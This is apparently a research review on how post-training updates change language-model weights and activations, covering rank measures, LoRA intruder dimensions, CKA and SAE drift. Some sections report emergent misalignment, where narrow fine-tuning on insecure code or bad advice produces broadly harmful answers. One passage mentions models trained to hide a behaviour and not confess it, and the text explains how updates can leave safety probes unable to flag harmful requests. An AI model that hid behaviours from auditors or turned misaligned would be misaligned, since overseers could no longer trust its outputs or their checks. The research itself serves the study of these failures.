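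Mukherjee and colleagues report that updates in four models had nearly full rank, with means between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. Rank counts singular values regardless of their size, and a high count rules out very little, since noise also scores 99.6 percent on Altaf's threshold count. Rounding to bf16 can add many tiny singular values, which such a count may include. These updates are sparse, but a sparse matrix can still have full rank, as a diagonal matrix can. Altaf's DPO run is a useful comparison because Mukherjee and colleagues count DPO as reinforcement learning. Its update has 97 percent of full rank by threshold count, but its stable rank is one-eighth that of noise.

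Cai and colleagues tested how well a model performs with only the strongest direction of each update. They scaled that direction up to match the norm of the whole update and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting models reached 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tasks. The share of the improvement they kept can be lower. If training had raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, a model at 79 percent would have 99 percent of the accuracy but 95 percent of the gain.

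The scaling matters more because it makes the direction stronger than it was in the trained model. A direction with a share p₁ of the update's energy has only √p₁ of its norm, so matching the full norm multiplies the direction by 1/√p₁. At a share of 5 percent, that makes it about 4.5 times as strong. The experiment therefore shows that a large step along one direction can reproduce most of the reasoning performance, but not that this direction makes up most of the update. Other strong directions also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues tested them alone, though by less.

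Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) connect the two reports in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. In models trained with automatically checked rewards, they found one large singular value followed by a long tail that holds almost all the energy. They write that without scaling, the strongest direction would be too weak to have an effect.

They also tested how keeping only the scaled direction affects other abilities, using one test of instruction following, two of general knowledge and one of safety. In four models trained solely with this kind of reinforcement learning, 15 of the 16 scores fell, by about 3 to 7 points. For example, the safety score of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 77.4 to 73.2. A fifth model, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, improved on three of the four tests.

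Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve abilities outside mathematics. They may be right, but the edit removes the weaker directions and amplifies the strongest one at the same time, so either change could have caused the losses. If they are right, a researcher who inspected only the strongest direction would find the change in reasoning but miss much of what matters for safety.

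The explanation given for the dominant direction is less convincing. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is δxᵀ, where x is the input to the matrix and δ is the signal backpropagated to its output. This outer product has rank one. But training averages over many tokens, and a sum of 1,000 such products can have rank 1,000. A few directions will dominate only if they recur across tokens. The same algebra applies to supervised fine-tuning, so it can't explain why reinforcement learning would be different.

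In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained the same code model with stricter and looser tests of program speed, then took the difference between the weights of two of the resulting models. The ten largest singular values of that difference held 10 to 19 percent of the energy in each layer. Even the top fifth of the directions held no more than 80 percent in any type of matrix.

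By the standard of a good low-rank approximation, this difference is indeed not low-rank, but it is also far from noise. In a random square matrix with 5,000 rows, no direction would hold more than about 4/5,000 of the energy, so the top ten would hold less than 1 percent. The difference between two trained models also isn't the update from the starting model. If θ₀ is the shared start and A and B are the two results, then

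A − B = (A − θ₀) − (B − θ₀).

Any change that both runs made equally cancels out. If both had the same dominant direction, most of it would be gone before Zheng and colleagues computed the singular values.

A single hypothetical update can fit all three descriptions. Suppose it has 4,000 directions, with 5 percent of the energy in the strongest and the rest spread equally across the others. It has full rank by threshold count and a stable rank of 20, and it takes about 3,580 directions to reach 90 percent of the energy. Scaling could also make its strongest direction 4.5 times as strong, which might be enough to change the model's behaviour.

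The choice of measure leaves one disagreement unexplained. Cai and colleagues also ran their test on supervised fine-tuning and distillation, where a single direction was not enough. The strongest direction also held a larger share of the norm in the reinforcement-learning updates. This looks like a real difference between the methods, but the supervised updates were also much larger, which could be part of the reason. Altaf's runs don't help much, because their only update from reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the OLMo stage, is too small to measure reliably above the rounding error. Comparing a full-precision update from a larger run with noise on all five measures would be much more informative.

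### When LoRA sets the limit

Some of the lowest reported ranks come from training methods that cap the rank of the update. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to play chess, using reinforcement learning with LoRA at a maximum rank of 32. The mean effective rank of the updates was 2.5, and in the matrix that changed most, one direction held 89 percent of the energy. Kshirsagar takes this as evidence that training made a small number of targeted adjustments.

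Part of that concentration came from the method, which limited the update to at most 32 of the thousands of possible directions before training began. A fairer noise baseline is the product of two random thin matrices of the same shapes. Its 32 nonzero singular values are nearly equal, so its effective rank is close to 32. The chess update's effective rank of 2.5 is still very low by comparison. But reinforcement learning does not explain the whole gap between 2.5 and the hundreds of directions in a full fine-tuning update.

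*Structure Over Scale* (2026) shows how much the maximum rank can affect the effective rank. In reinforcement-learning runs on the same mathematics data with Qwen3-8B, the effective rank rose from 1.0 to 13.8 as the maximum rose from 1 to 64. With a maximum of 1, the effective rank has to be 1.0 however the training goes. With a maximum of 64, the update used far fewer directions than it could have, so the limit alone doesn't explain the concentration. Raising the maximum to 128 and 256 gave effective ranks of 9.7 and 18.0, but training collapsed in both runs. The paper uses "participation ratio" to mean the exponential of an entropy, not the formula in the table above, so values with the same label aren't always comparable.

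Even when the rank limit is loose, LoRA may favour a few strong directions. Altaf cites a 2025 paper by Shuttleworth and colleagues, which found that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights while full fine-tuning does not. A low effective rank in a LoRA model is therefore weak evidence about what full fine-tuning would have done to the same model.

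## What a small or low-rank update implies for activations and behaviour

In a single layer, a small update changes the output only a little for an average input. A low-rank update of the same size has the same average effect, but it concentrates the change on fewer inputs and changes some outputs much more. Neither small size nor low rank usefully limits the change after many layers. One update can improve a model while another of the same size and rank ruins it.

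### The effect on one layer

Fine-tuning changes a matrix's output for an input x from Wx to Wx + ΔWx. With singular values σᵢ, input directions vᵢ and output directions uᵢ, the change is

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Each term multiplies the component of x along one input direction by its singular value and adds the result along the matching output direction. The earlier 2×2 update had singular values of 0.3 and 0.1. The input (1, 0) has equal components along both input directions, so its output changes by (0.15, 0.15) + (0.05, −0.05) = (0.2, 0.1).

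The change is largest when x points along v₁, where its length is σ₁‖x‖ and ‖x‖ is the length of x. For an average input it is much smaller. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction in k dimensions, the average of (vᵢ·x)² is ‖x‖²/k. Adding up the terms gives a root-mean-square change of ‖ΔW‖‖x‖/√k, where ‖ΔW‖ is the Frobenius norm. The same calculation for W gives a typical output of ‖W‖‖x‖/√k. The ratio of these two values is the relative update size, so a 2 percent update changes outputs by about 2 percent.

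The rank doesn't affect this average, but it does affect the maximum. The largest singular value equals ‖ΔW‖ divided by the square root of the stable rank, so

largest change / typical output = relative update size × √(k / stable rank).

For a 2 percent update to a matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Update spread equally over | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
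| 1,000 directions | 2% | 2% |
| 100 directions | 2% | 6% |
| 10 directions | 2% | 20% |
| 1 direction | 2% | 63% |

In the last row, the update changes the output for an input along the direction v₁ by 0.02 × √1000, or 63 percent of a typical output, but leaves the output for an input at right angles to v₁ exactly the same. For an update of fixed size, a lower rank therefore means a larger worst-case change in output.

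The stable rank of fine-tuning updates varies widely between released models. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M both have weights that differ from the base model's by just under 8 percent, but Altaf measured an average stable rank of 28 percent of the maximum for the Qwen update and 3.9 percent for the SmolLM2 update. For a square matrix with these average values, the largest change to the output would be about 15 percent of a typical output in the Qwen model and 38 percent in the SmolLM2 model. The update from OLMo 2's reinforcement-learning stage has an even lower stable rank, 1.3 percent of the maximum, but it is so small that the largest change would be under 3 percent.

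Real activations don't point equally in all directions, and an update's input directions depend on the fine-tuning data. The gradient for one token is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input activation and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Under plain gradient descent, every input direction of ΔW is therefore a combination of activations that occurred during fine-tuning. This connection is weaker for optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam. Inputs similar to the fine-tuning data are thus more likely than random ones to be near the worst case, where ΔW changes the layer's output most. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt's activations before a narrow fine-tune could predict how well aligned the model's answer to it would be afterwards, and a similar effect may explain this result.

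### What a low-rank update leaves unchanged

Low rank does protect some findings within the updated layer. Suppose a probe reads the output of the updated matrix along a direction w. The update changes the probe's score by

w·ΔWx = σ₁(w·u₁)(v₁·x) + σ₂(w·u₂)(v₂·x) + …

If w is at right angles to every output direction uᵢ, the probe's score stays the same for all inputs. A rank-16 LoRA update to a matrix with 5,120 outputs has only 16 output directions, so the score is unchanged for any w in the 5,104-dimensional space at right angles to them. An ordinary fine-tuning update uses nearly every direction, so it gives no such exact guarantee, although the score will change little if the probe overlaps only with the update's weak directions.

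An update that leaves a probe's score unchanged at one layer can still change it at the next, even if fine-tuning leaves the next layer's weights alone. For example, suppose a residual stream has two entries, (0.8, 0.3), and a probe flags a token when the second entry is above 0.5. The update adds 0.5 to the first entry, giving (1.3, 0.3), so the probe's score is still 0.3. If the next layer adds to the second entry any amount by which the first exceeds 1, it adds nothing in the original model but 0.3 in the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's second entry is then 0.6, and the probe flags the token.

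Normalisation can have a similar effect. Transformers usually rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP block. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1 its second entry is 0.8. If an update doubles the first entry to 6, the second entry falls to about 0.55 after rescaling, even though the update left it at 4.

Many updated matrices also don't write to the residual stream directly. For example, an attention head's query matrix helps determine which earlier tokens the head attends to. If an update changes which tokens those are, the head's unchanged output matrix writes different information to the residual stream, in directions unrelated to the query update's output directions. The query update alone is therefore not enough to determine which residual-stream directions will be unaffected.

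Even the direct effects of low-rank updates accumulate across layers. A transformer layer has two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP. In a model with 48 layers and a width of 5,120, rank-16 updates to all 96 of these matrices can change the residual stream along up to 1,536 independent directions, or 30 percent of its dimensions.

### Random updates of the same size

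One argument that post-training is superficial uses the rank of the weights instead of the rank of the update. *Timber* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven base models from the Llama and Qwen3 families with their instruct versions. The effective rank of each weight matrix was almost identical before and after post-training, at about 85 percent of the maximum on average. In one attention matrix of Qwen3-14B, it was 935 in both versions. Wu and colleagues inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions in the weights and the knowledge from pretraining, and took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

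The inference is weak because effective rank depends only on singular values. Rotating a matrix's output directions leaves every singular value the same, so a model with randomly rotated weights would have the same effective ranks but produce nonsense. A small update can also change the large singular values only slightly, since none of them can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW.

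Altaf tested the claim by comparing real updates with random ones. The test confirmed the original measurement: post-training changed the effective rank of W by 0.13 percent in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.06 percent in Qwen3-8B. But on all seven base-to-instruct pairs in Altaf's own sample, a random update of the same size also changed it by at most 0.5 percent. The real updates changed it 1.6 to 3.8 times less than the random ones, so they have some structure, but it is visible only in the comparison.

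Altaf then checked whether a model still works after a random update. For each attention and MLP matrix in Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf drew a random matrix, scaled it to the Frobenius norm of the real update and added it to the weights. In another version, the random update also had the real update's singular values, so only the directions were random. The models then answered the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set.

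| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base + random update, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base + random update, second draw | 4.8% | – |
| Base + real singular values in random directions | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Instruct (base + real update) | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Instruct + random update | 11.9% | – |

The version with the real singular values is the most informative because it matches the real update in size and in every measure of rank from the previous section, yet it cut accuracy from 59.5 to 5.8 percent. A calculation based only on the singular values of ΔW therefore can't distinguish it from the real update, which produced a working assistant.

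Some of the drop in accuracy comes from answers that hit the length limit. Between 29 and 59 percent of the randomly updated base models' answers did so, compared with 5 percent of the base model's. But even among finished answers, the updated models got only 7 to 8 percent right, compared with 63 percent for the base model, so the length limit doesn't explain most of the drop.

Whether an update looks harmful also depends on the prompt and the test. The base and instruct models each used their own prompt format, and when Altaf gave the base model's prompt to the base model plus the real update, accuracy was only 19.9 percent. Many of those answers were cut off, however, and 42 percent of the finished ones were right. On Wikipedia text, the real update raised perplexity (lower means better prediction) from 18.1 to 50.1, while either kind of random update raised it only to 33.1. Altaf attributes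 the larger rise to the instruct model having become less suited to plain web text.

Altaf ran the accuracy test on only one task and one model, Qwen3-0.6B. That model had the largest update of the seven pairs, at 12.7 percent, and a random update the size of OLMo 2's 0.3 percent reinforcement-learning stage would probably do much less harm. A model's outputs change continuously with its weights, so any update below some size must be harmless. These results don't locate that size, but they show that updates within the usual range for instruction tuning can be well above it.

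### Low-rank updates with broad effects

Random updates show that an update can do damage even if it is small or low-rank. Trained low-rank updates can also change behaviour far beyond the subject of the training data. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

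A single rank-one adapter can be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, following an experiment by Turner and colleagues (2025). Misaligned answers to eight harmless questions became much more frequent early in training. The adapter was low-rank but not necessarily small, because LoRA multiplies the product of the adapter's two matrices, BA, by a chosen factor, which Rao and colleagues set to 256.

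Rao and colleagues also warn that the effect is fragile. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and more bad advice didn't misalign it again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

Rank-one adapters can also change predictions that the training never targeted. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Nguyen (2026) gave models an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless and a harmful task. A neutral model should predict heads and tails equally often, but Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct strongly favoured the result that led to the harmless task. Rank-one adapters trained on bad financial or sports advice removed about half of this bias, although their training covered only the assistant's replies.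 Rank-32 adapters removed much more, but they also differed in which matrices they changed and how strongly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank directly. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with code. They also measured the average change in activations and compared its direction with a "persona direction", the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. (Other researchers have found similar directions with SAEs.)

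| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Cosine between activation change and persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | – |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Misalignment was broadest at the lowest rank. At higher ranks the model answered in code more often, which could have hidden misalignment, but the misalignment rate also fell from 15.8 to 3.1 percent among coherent prose answers. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens an existing tendency to misbehave. Activations moved by 88 units in the rank-one model and 154 in the fully fine-tuned one, so the model whose activations moved less was more misaligned.

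The effect of rank seems to depend on the model and the training data, and there is no general rule that a lower rank is safer or more dangerous. The same experiment on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions produced at most about 2 percent misaligned answers at every rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice produced 22 percent.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested update size separately by repeating the full fine-tuning on insecure code with an increasing penalty on distance from the original weights. As the penalty grew, insecure code fell from 9.9 percent to zero, while misaligned answers stayed between 0.1 and 1.1 percent. In this case, shrinking the update removed what the training was meant to teach without making the update behave like a low-rank one. The test used one random seed and only a model that was hardly misaligned to begin with, so it can't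 show whether shrinking an update would prevent misalignment.

Restricting an update's directions can also fail to prevent misaligned behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a small set of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning, by comparing activations on the same response after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful. Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing them from the weight gradients instead made almost no difference, with 26.6 percent misaligned answers compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction.

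This fits the earlier point that a readout can change even when the update doesn't write along it. However, Nadaf measured answers here, so the model could have become misaligned through other directions. More direct evidence comes from edits to models that were already misaligned. After one such edit, about 97 percent of the activation signal associated with misalignment formed again inside the directions the edit had cleared. Removing the directions from the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so some of the drop to zero may reflect a failure to learn the data at all.

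### New dominant directions in LoRA models

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) call the new dominant directions that LoRA adds to the weights "intruder dimensions". To find them, they compare each of the ten strongest output directions of the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW with every output direction of W. A direction is an intruder if its cosine similarity with each output direction of W is below a chosen threshold.

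In Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on code or mathematics, intruders appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, and neither did a rank-2,048 LoRA update on mathematics. The formula for the largest change may explain this. For an update of fixed size, a lower rank makes the strongest direction of ΔW stronger, so it can be comparable in strength to the main directions of W. Full fine-tuning spreads its update across more directions and mostly adjusts those already in W.

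Intruders seem to cause some of the forgetting that follows fine-tuning. Across training runs of a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on text like its pretraining data, but no clear relationship with accuracy on the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues also reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix of a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics to 30 percent of its strength. This reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1 percent. Weakening ordinary directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit was specific to intruders.

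Even so, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, except at high learning rates. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task, the LoRA model lost performance on earlier tasks faster than the fully fine-tuned one, especially at low ranks. Each task added new intruder dimensions. Developers who release a series of LoRA updates therefore can't rely on the low rank of each update to ensure that earlier findings still hold.

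### Which parts of an update carry the behaviour

If we knew which part of an update changed the model's behaviour, we could check only the findings that depend on that part. Sometimes the update's strongest directions are enough to preserve nearly all of the performance gain. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* reports that a compact core, in some cases only 0.58 percent of the parameters, kept over 99 percent of the performance gained in post-training.

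Different directions in an update can also carry different behaviours. *svd on weight differences for model auditing* describes tests on models that had a hidden behaviour and were further trained not to confess it. Reducing the weight differences to rank one could keep the hidden behaviour while removing the effect of the training against confession.

In other cases the behaviour is spread over many directions. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest directions of the full fine-tuning update from training on bad medical advice, the misalignment returned gradually as they added more directions. They tested up to 256 directions before the misalignment rate levelled off near its full value.

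The weakest directions seem to matter least. Deleting them from Qwen3-0.6B's update had no measurable effect in the test described earlier, although Wu and colleagues reported that weakening them raised the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 23.7 to 28.8 percent. When Altaf repeated that edit, accuracy changed by less than a point. Shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3.4 points and lowered it on the science questions by 3.1 points, though that drop could be chance because there were only 198 questions.

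An update can also be separated by component rather than by direction. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, did this with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the last six layers of its image network on five classification tasks. For each group of weights, they then tested the model with only that group's changes undone and with only that group's changes kept. The table shows the results for the MLP matrices and for the attention value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. The two flower rows are the same task on a larger and a smaller model.

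| Task | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Gain kept with value-output changes only | Gain kept with MLP changes only | Points lost without value-output changes | Points lost without MLP changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6% → 98.5% | 81% | 99% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Flowers (larger model) | 78.7% → 99.0% | 55% | 86% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% → 97.7% | 87% | 96% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
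| Aircraft | 31.1% → 74.3% | 43% | 68% | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Flowers (smaller model) | 69.7% → 97.4% | 44% | 81% | 3.0 | 12.4 |

On the chart task, undoing the value-output changes did not lower accuracy, yet those changes alone recovered 81 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. The MLP changes alone recovered 99 percent, so the two groups can largely substitute for each other. They overlapped less on the aircraft task, where undoing either group noticeably lowered accuracy.

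The number of changed weights doesn't explain the recovery. Liao and colleagues found that, in all five cases, the value-output weights recovered more of the improvement in loss than any of ten random sets with the same number of weights in each layer. However, this comparison doesn't fully control for size, because the random sets could differ in norm.

On the chart task, fine-tuning also raised accuracy from 13.6 to 98.5 percent with little visible change in the main directions of the weights. The space spanned by the eight strongest directions of the value-output matrices had an overlap of 0.9993 before and after fine-tuning. Undoing the value-output changes didn't reduce accuracy, so researchers who measured only accuracy could have concluded that those changes were irrelevant. But undoing them did narrow the model's margin between the correct answer and the runner-up. CLIP is an image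 classifier, and the result may not carry over to language models in detail, but researchers run the same risk whenever they test part of an update by undoing it.

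## How similar the activations are before and after fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, a model's activations usually look almost the same as before. Their cosine similarity to the original activations is often above 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, and the largest changes tend to come in the last layers. But a similarity of 0.96 can still mean a change more than a quarter as long as the original activation, and in one study a change of that size came with a very different set of SAE latents.

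### Measures of drift

To measure representational drift, researchers run both models on the same text and compare their activations at the same layer and token. If x is the earlier model's activation and x′ the fine-tuned model's, the token-wise cosine is

(x · x′) / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖),

averaged over all tokens. The mean squared difference is the average of ‖x′ − x‖². It depends on the scale of the activations, so it means little without the typical length of x. Some researchers average the activations of each model first and report the distance between the two averages.

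Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which became popular for neural networks through *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares the relations between inputs instead of the individual vectors. Stack the activations for n inputs as the rows of X and X′, and subtract the average row from each matrix. Then, with Frobenius norms,

CKA = ‖XᵀX′‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖X′ᵀX′‖).

CKA can also be computed by making a table, for each model, of the dot products between every pair of centred activations, then taking the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 whenever one table is a scaled copy of the other, even if fine-tuning changed every activation.

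The measures respond to different changes:

| Change after fine-tuning | Cosine | Mean squared difference | Distance between averages | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every activation doubles in length | Same | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Every activation gains the same extra vector | Changes | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Every activation turns by the same rotation | Changes | Changes | Usually changes | Same |
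| Activations move in ways that cancel out on average | Changes | Changes | Same | Usually changes |

Probes and SAEs can fail under any of these changes, including the three that leave CKA the same. Suppose harmful requests have the activation (1, 0), harmless ones have (−1, 0), and a probe flags a request when the first entry is positive. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1). The dot products between activations don't change, so CKA is exactly 1, but the first entry is now zero for every request and the probe can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

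According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a high CKA still implies that the two sets of activations match closely after a suitable rotation and rescaling. Fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate a whole residual stream, because the later layers' weights would have to rotate to match. A high token-wise cosine rules out a large rotation of the typical activation, so it makes sense to report it alongside CKA.

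### How reliable CKA is

The more serious problem with CKA is that high-variance directions dominate it, because each direction counts in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose the activations have two unrelated entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. If fine-tuning replaces the weaker entry with unrelated noise of the same strength, CKA falls only to about 0.9999, even though a probe that read this entry would now do no better than chance.

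Small random changes also barely affect CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If a random change to the distances between inputs has size r relative to the overall spread of those distances, CKA falls by about r²/2. A 10 percent change therefore lowers CKA by about 0.005, and a CKA of 0.98 is compatible with a 20 percent change.

Estimates of CKA also tend to be too high when there are few inputs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that even unrelated activations get a positive score, which grows with the ratio of the model's width to the number of inputs. For random activations of width d on n inputs, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), so a width of 4,000 and 1,000 inputs would give about 0.8. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no estimator can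 entirely remove the bias from CKA. They give an unbiased estimator for the square of a related distance that omits CKA's normalisation, but they don't recommend any single measure over all others.

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance score can be much lower than 0.8. Gröger and colleagues find this score by shuffling one model's inputs so that the pairs no longer match, then recomputing the score. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.79 between two layers of a robot-control model, and 0.02 after shuffling. But shuffling only tests whether two sets of activations are related at all, which nobody doubts for a model and its fine-tuned version. It doesn't show how much drift is too much.

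A low CKA doesn't prove that an important change occurred either. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the score between otherwise identical representations. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models that were trained to have a low CKA with one another and still produced very similar outputs.

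### Drift by layer

In most comparisons, activations change little through the middle of the model and more at the end. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions whose only further training was supervised fine-tuning. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The distance between average activations was below 1 in most layers but above 12 at the end. Some of that rise may occur because activations become much larger in the last layers.

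Reinforcement learning seems to cause much less drift, as one would expect from its small updates. *PRISM* (2026) reports a CKA above 0.998 at every layer after this stage, in three model families and on encyclopaedia text, web text and mathematics problems. However, both *PRISM* and Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over each input's tokens before computing CKA. Averaging could largely hide a change on a few tokens, such as those where a model decides whether to refuse.

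Cosines for individual tokens or examples can be lower. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured the layer-14 representations of entities that were not in the training data. Their average cosine with the earlier representations was about 0.89 after long supervised fine-tuning on new facts, and about 0.95 with self-distillation, which uses a model's own outputs as training targets. The entities' nearest neighbours also changed, so the representations had moved relative to one another.

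The layers that change most during fine-tuning aren't necessarily the most important for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on classification, question answering and translation. They estimated how much each component contributed to the fine-tuned model's answers, and found only a weak correlation with how much the layers had changed. Researchers therefore can't use the amount of change in each layer to decide which findings to recheck first.

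### Similar activations, different SAE latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared raw activations with SAE latents in the same models. The starting point was Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned, so the results concern a further round of fine-tuning. Chopra trained all the weights of four copies, each on a different task:

- judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI)
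- school mathematics (GSM8K)
- refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak)
- calling software tools in a fixed format

The first three had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. Chopra then ran the original and fine-tuned models on held-out examples of the same task and passed both sets of activations through the frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. The table gives the average cosines at the end of training, using the SAEs with about 262,000 latents.

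| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Latents, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.992 | 0.830 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.993 | 0.909 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.995 | 0.957 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

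The raw cosine similarity never fell below 0.96, but the latent cosine similarity fell to 0.557 at layer 22 on MultiNLI. (Chopra's introduction gives 0.509 for the same result.) The latents also kept changing after the raw activations had nearly settled. Between 400 and 2,000 MultiNLI examples, the raw cosine at layer 22 fell from 0.971 to 0.960, while the latent cosine fell from 0.740 to 0.557.

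These figures are compatible, partly because activations can change considerably and still have a high cosine similarity, as weights can. When the cosine between two vectors is c, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other has √(1 − c²) of that vector's length. That is 28 percent at a cosine of 0.96, 20 percent at 0.98, and still 9 percent at the 0.996 measured at layer 7.

Components that all activations share can also raise the cosine. For example, imagine that every activation has 10 as its first entry and only the other two entries depend on the text. If fine-tuning changes an activation from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), the part that depends on the text turns by 90 degrees, but the cosine is still 0.96. The SAEs subtract a fixed vector before encoding an activation, which can remove much of the shared component and make the latents more sensitive to the rest. Chopra doesn't report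 the cosine between activations on unrelated tokens in the original model, which would help check for this effect. If that cosine were already 0.9, then 0.96 would be much weaker evidence that fine-tuning had preserved the activations.

Thresholds then turn small changes into large ones. If a latent has a threshold of 1 and its input falls from 1.02 to 0.98, its output drops from 1.02 to zero. If ten equally strong latents are active on a token, and three of them switch off while three others of the same strength switch on, the latent cosine is 0.7, about the value for the safety-tuned model at layer 22. In a dictionary of 262,000 latents, some of the new latents may mean nearly the same as the ones they replaced, but that similarity doesn't raise the cosine. But Chopra found the same overall pattern with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so it isn't limited to the widest SAEs.

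Chopra interprets the fall in latent cosine as a large semantic change that is not visible in the raw activations. The SAEs were frozen, so the change must come from the model, but its size is hard to interpret without a control. An obvious control is to add a random vector to each original activation, scaled to give the same raw cosine as fine-tuning did, and pass the result through the SAE. If the latents changed just as much, the fall in latent cosine would mainly reflect their sensitivity to any disturbance of that size. Chopra did not run this test. A random vector might disturb the latents too little to be a fair comparison, because in a space of 1,152 dimensions it has only about 3 percent of its length along any particular direction. A better control would draw the disturbance from directions in which the activations normally vary.

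Even without the control, the table gives a reason not to use raw cosine as a proxy for latent cosine. At layer 22, the safety-tuned model has a higher raw cosine than the tool-calling model (0.980 versus 0.976) but a much lower latent cosine (0.707 versus 0.873). The comparison is imperfect because each model was tested on its own task and tool calling had only 13 test examples. A low latent cosine also doesn't mean that the SAE has stopped working, since it may still reconstruct the new activations well.

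### The shape of the drift

Chopra also measured how many directions the drift is spread across. For each token, Chopra subtracted the original activation from the fine-tuned one, removed the average difference, and computed the singular values of the resulting matrix. The strongest direction held 68 to 89 percent of the variance at layer 7, depending on the task, and 17 to 33 percent at layer 22. These shares correspond to a stable rank of 1.1 to 1.5 at layer 7 and 3 to 6 at layer 22.

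Both are very low. For a random matrix with 2,000 tokens and 1,152 dimensions, the earlier formula gives a stable rank of about 370, with 0.3 percent of the variance in the strongest direction. But random noise is a weak baseline because activations are themselves concentrated in a few directions. Comparing the drift with the original activations would be more informative, but Chopra gives no figures for those.

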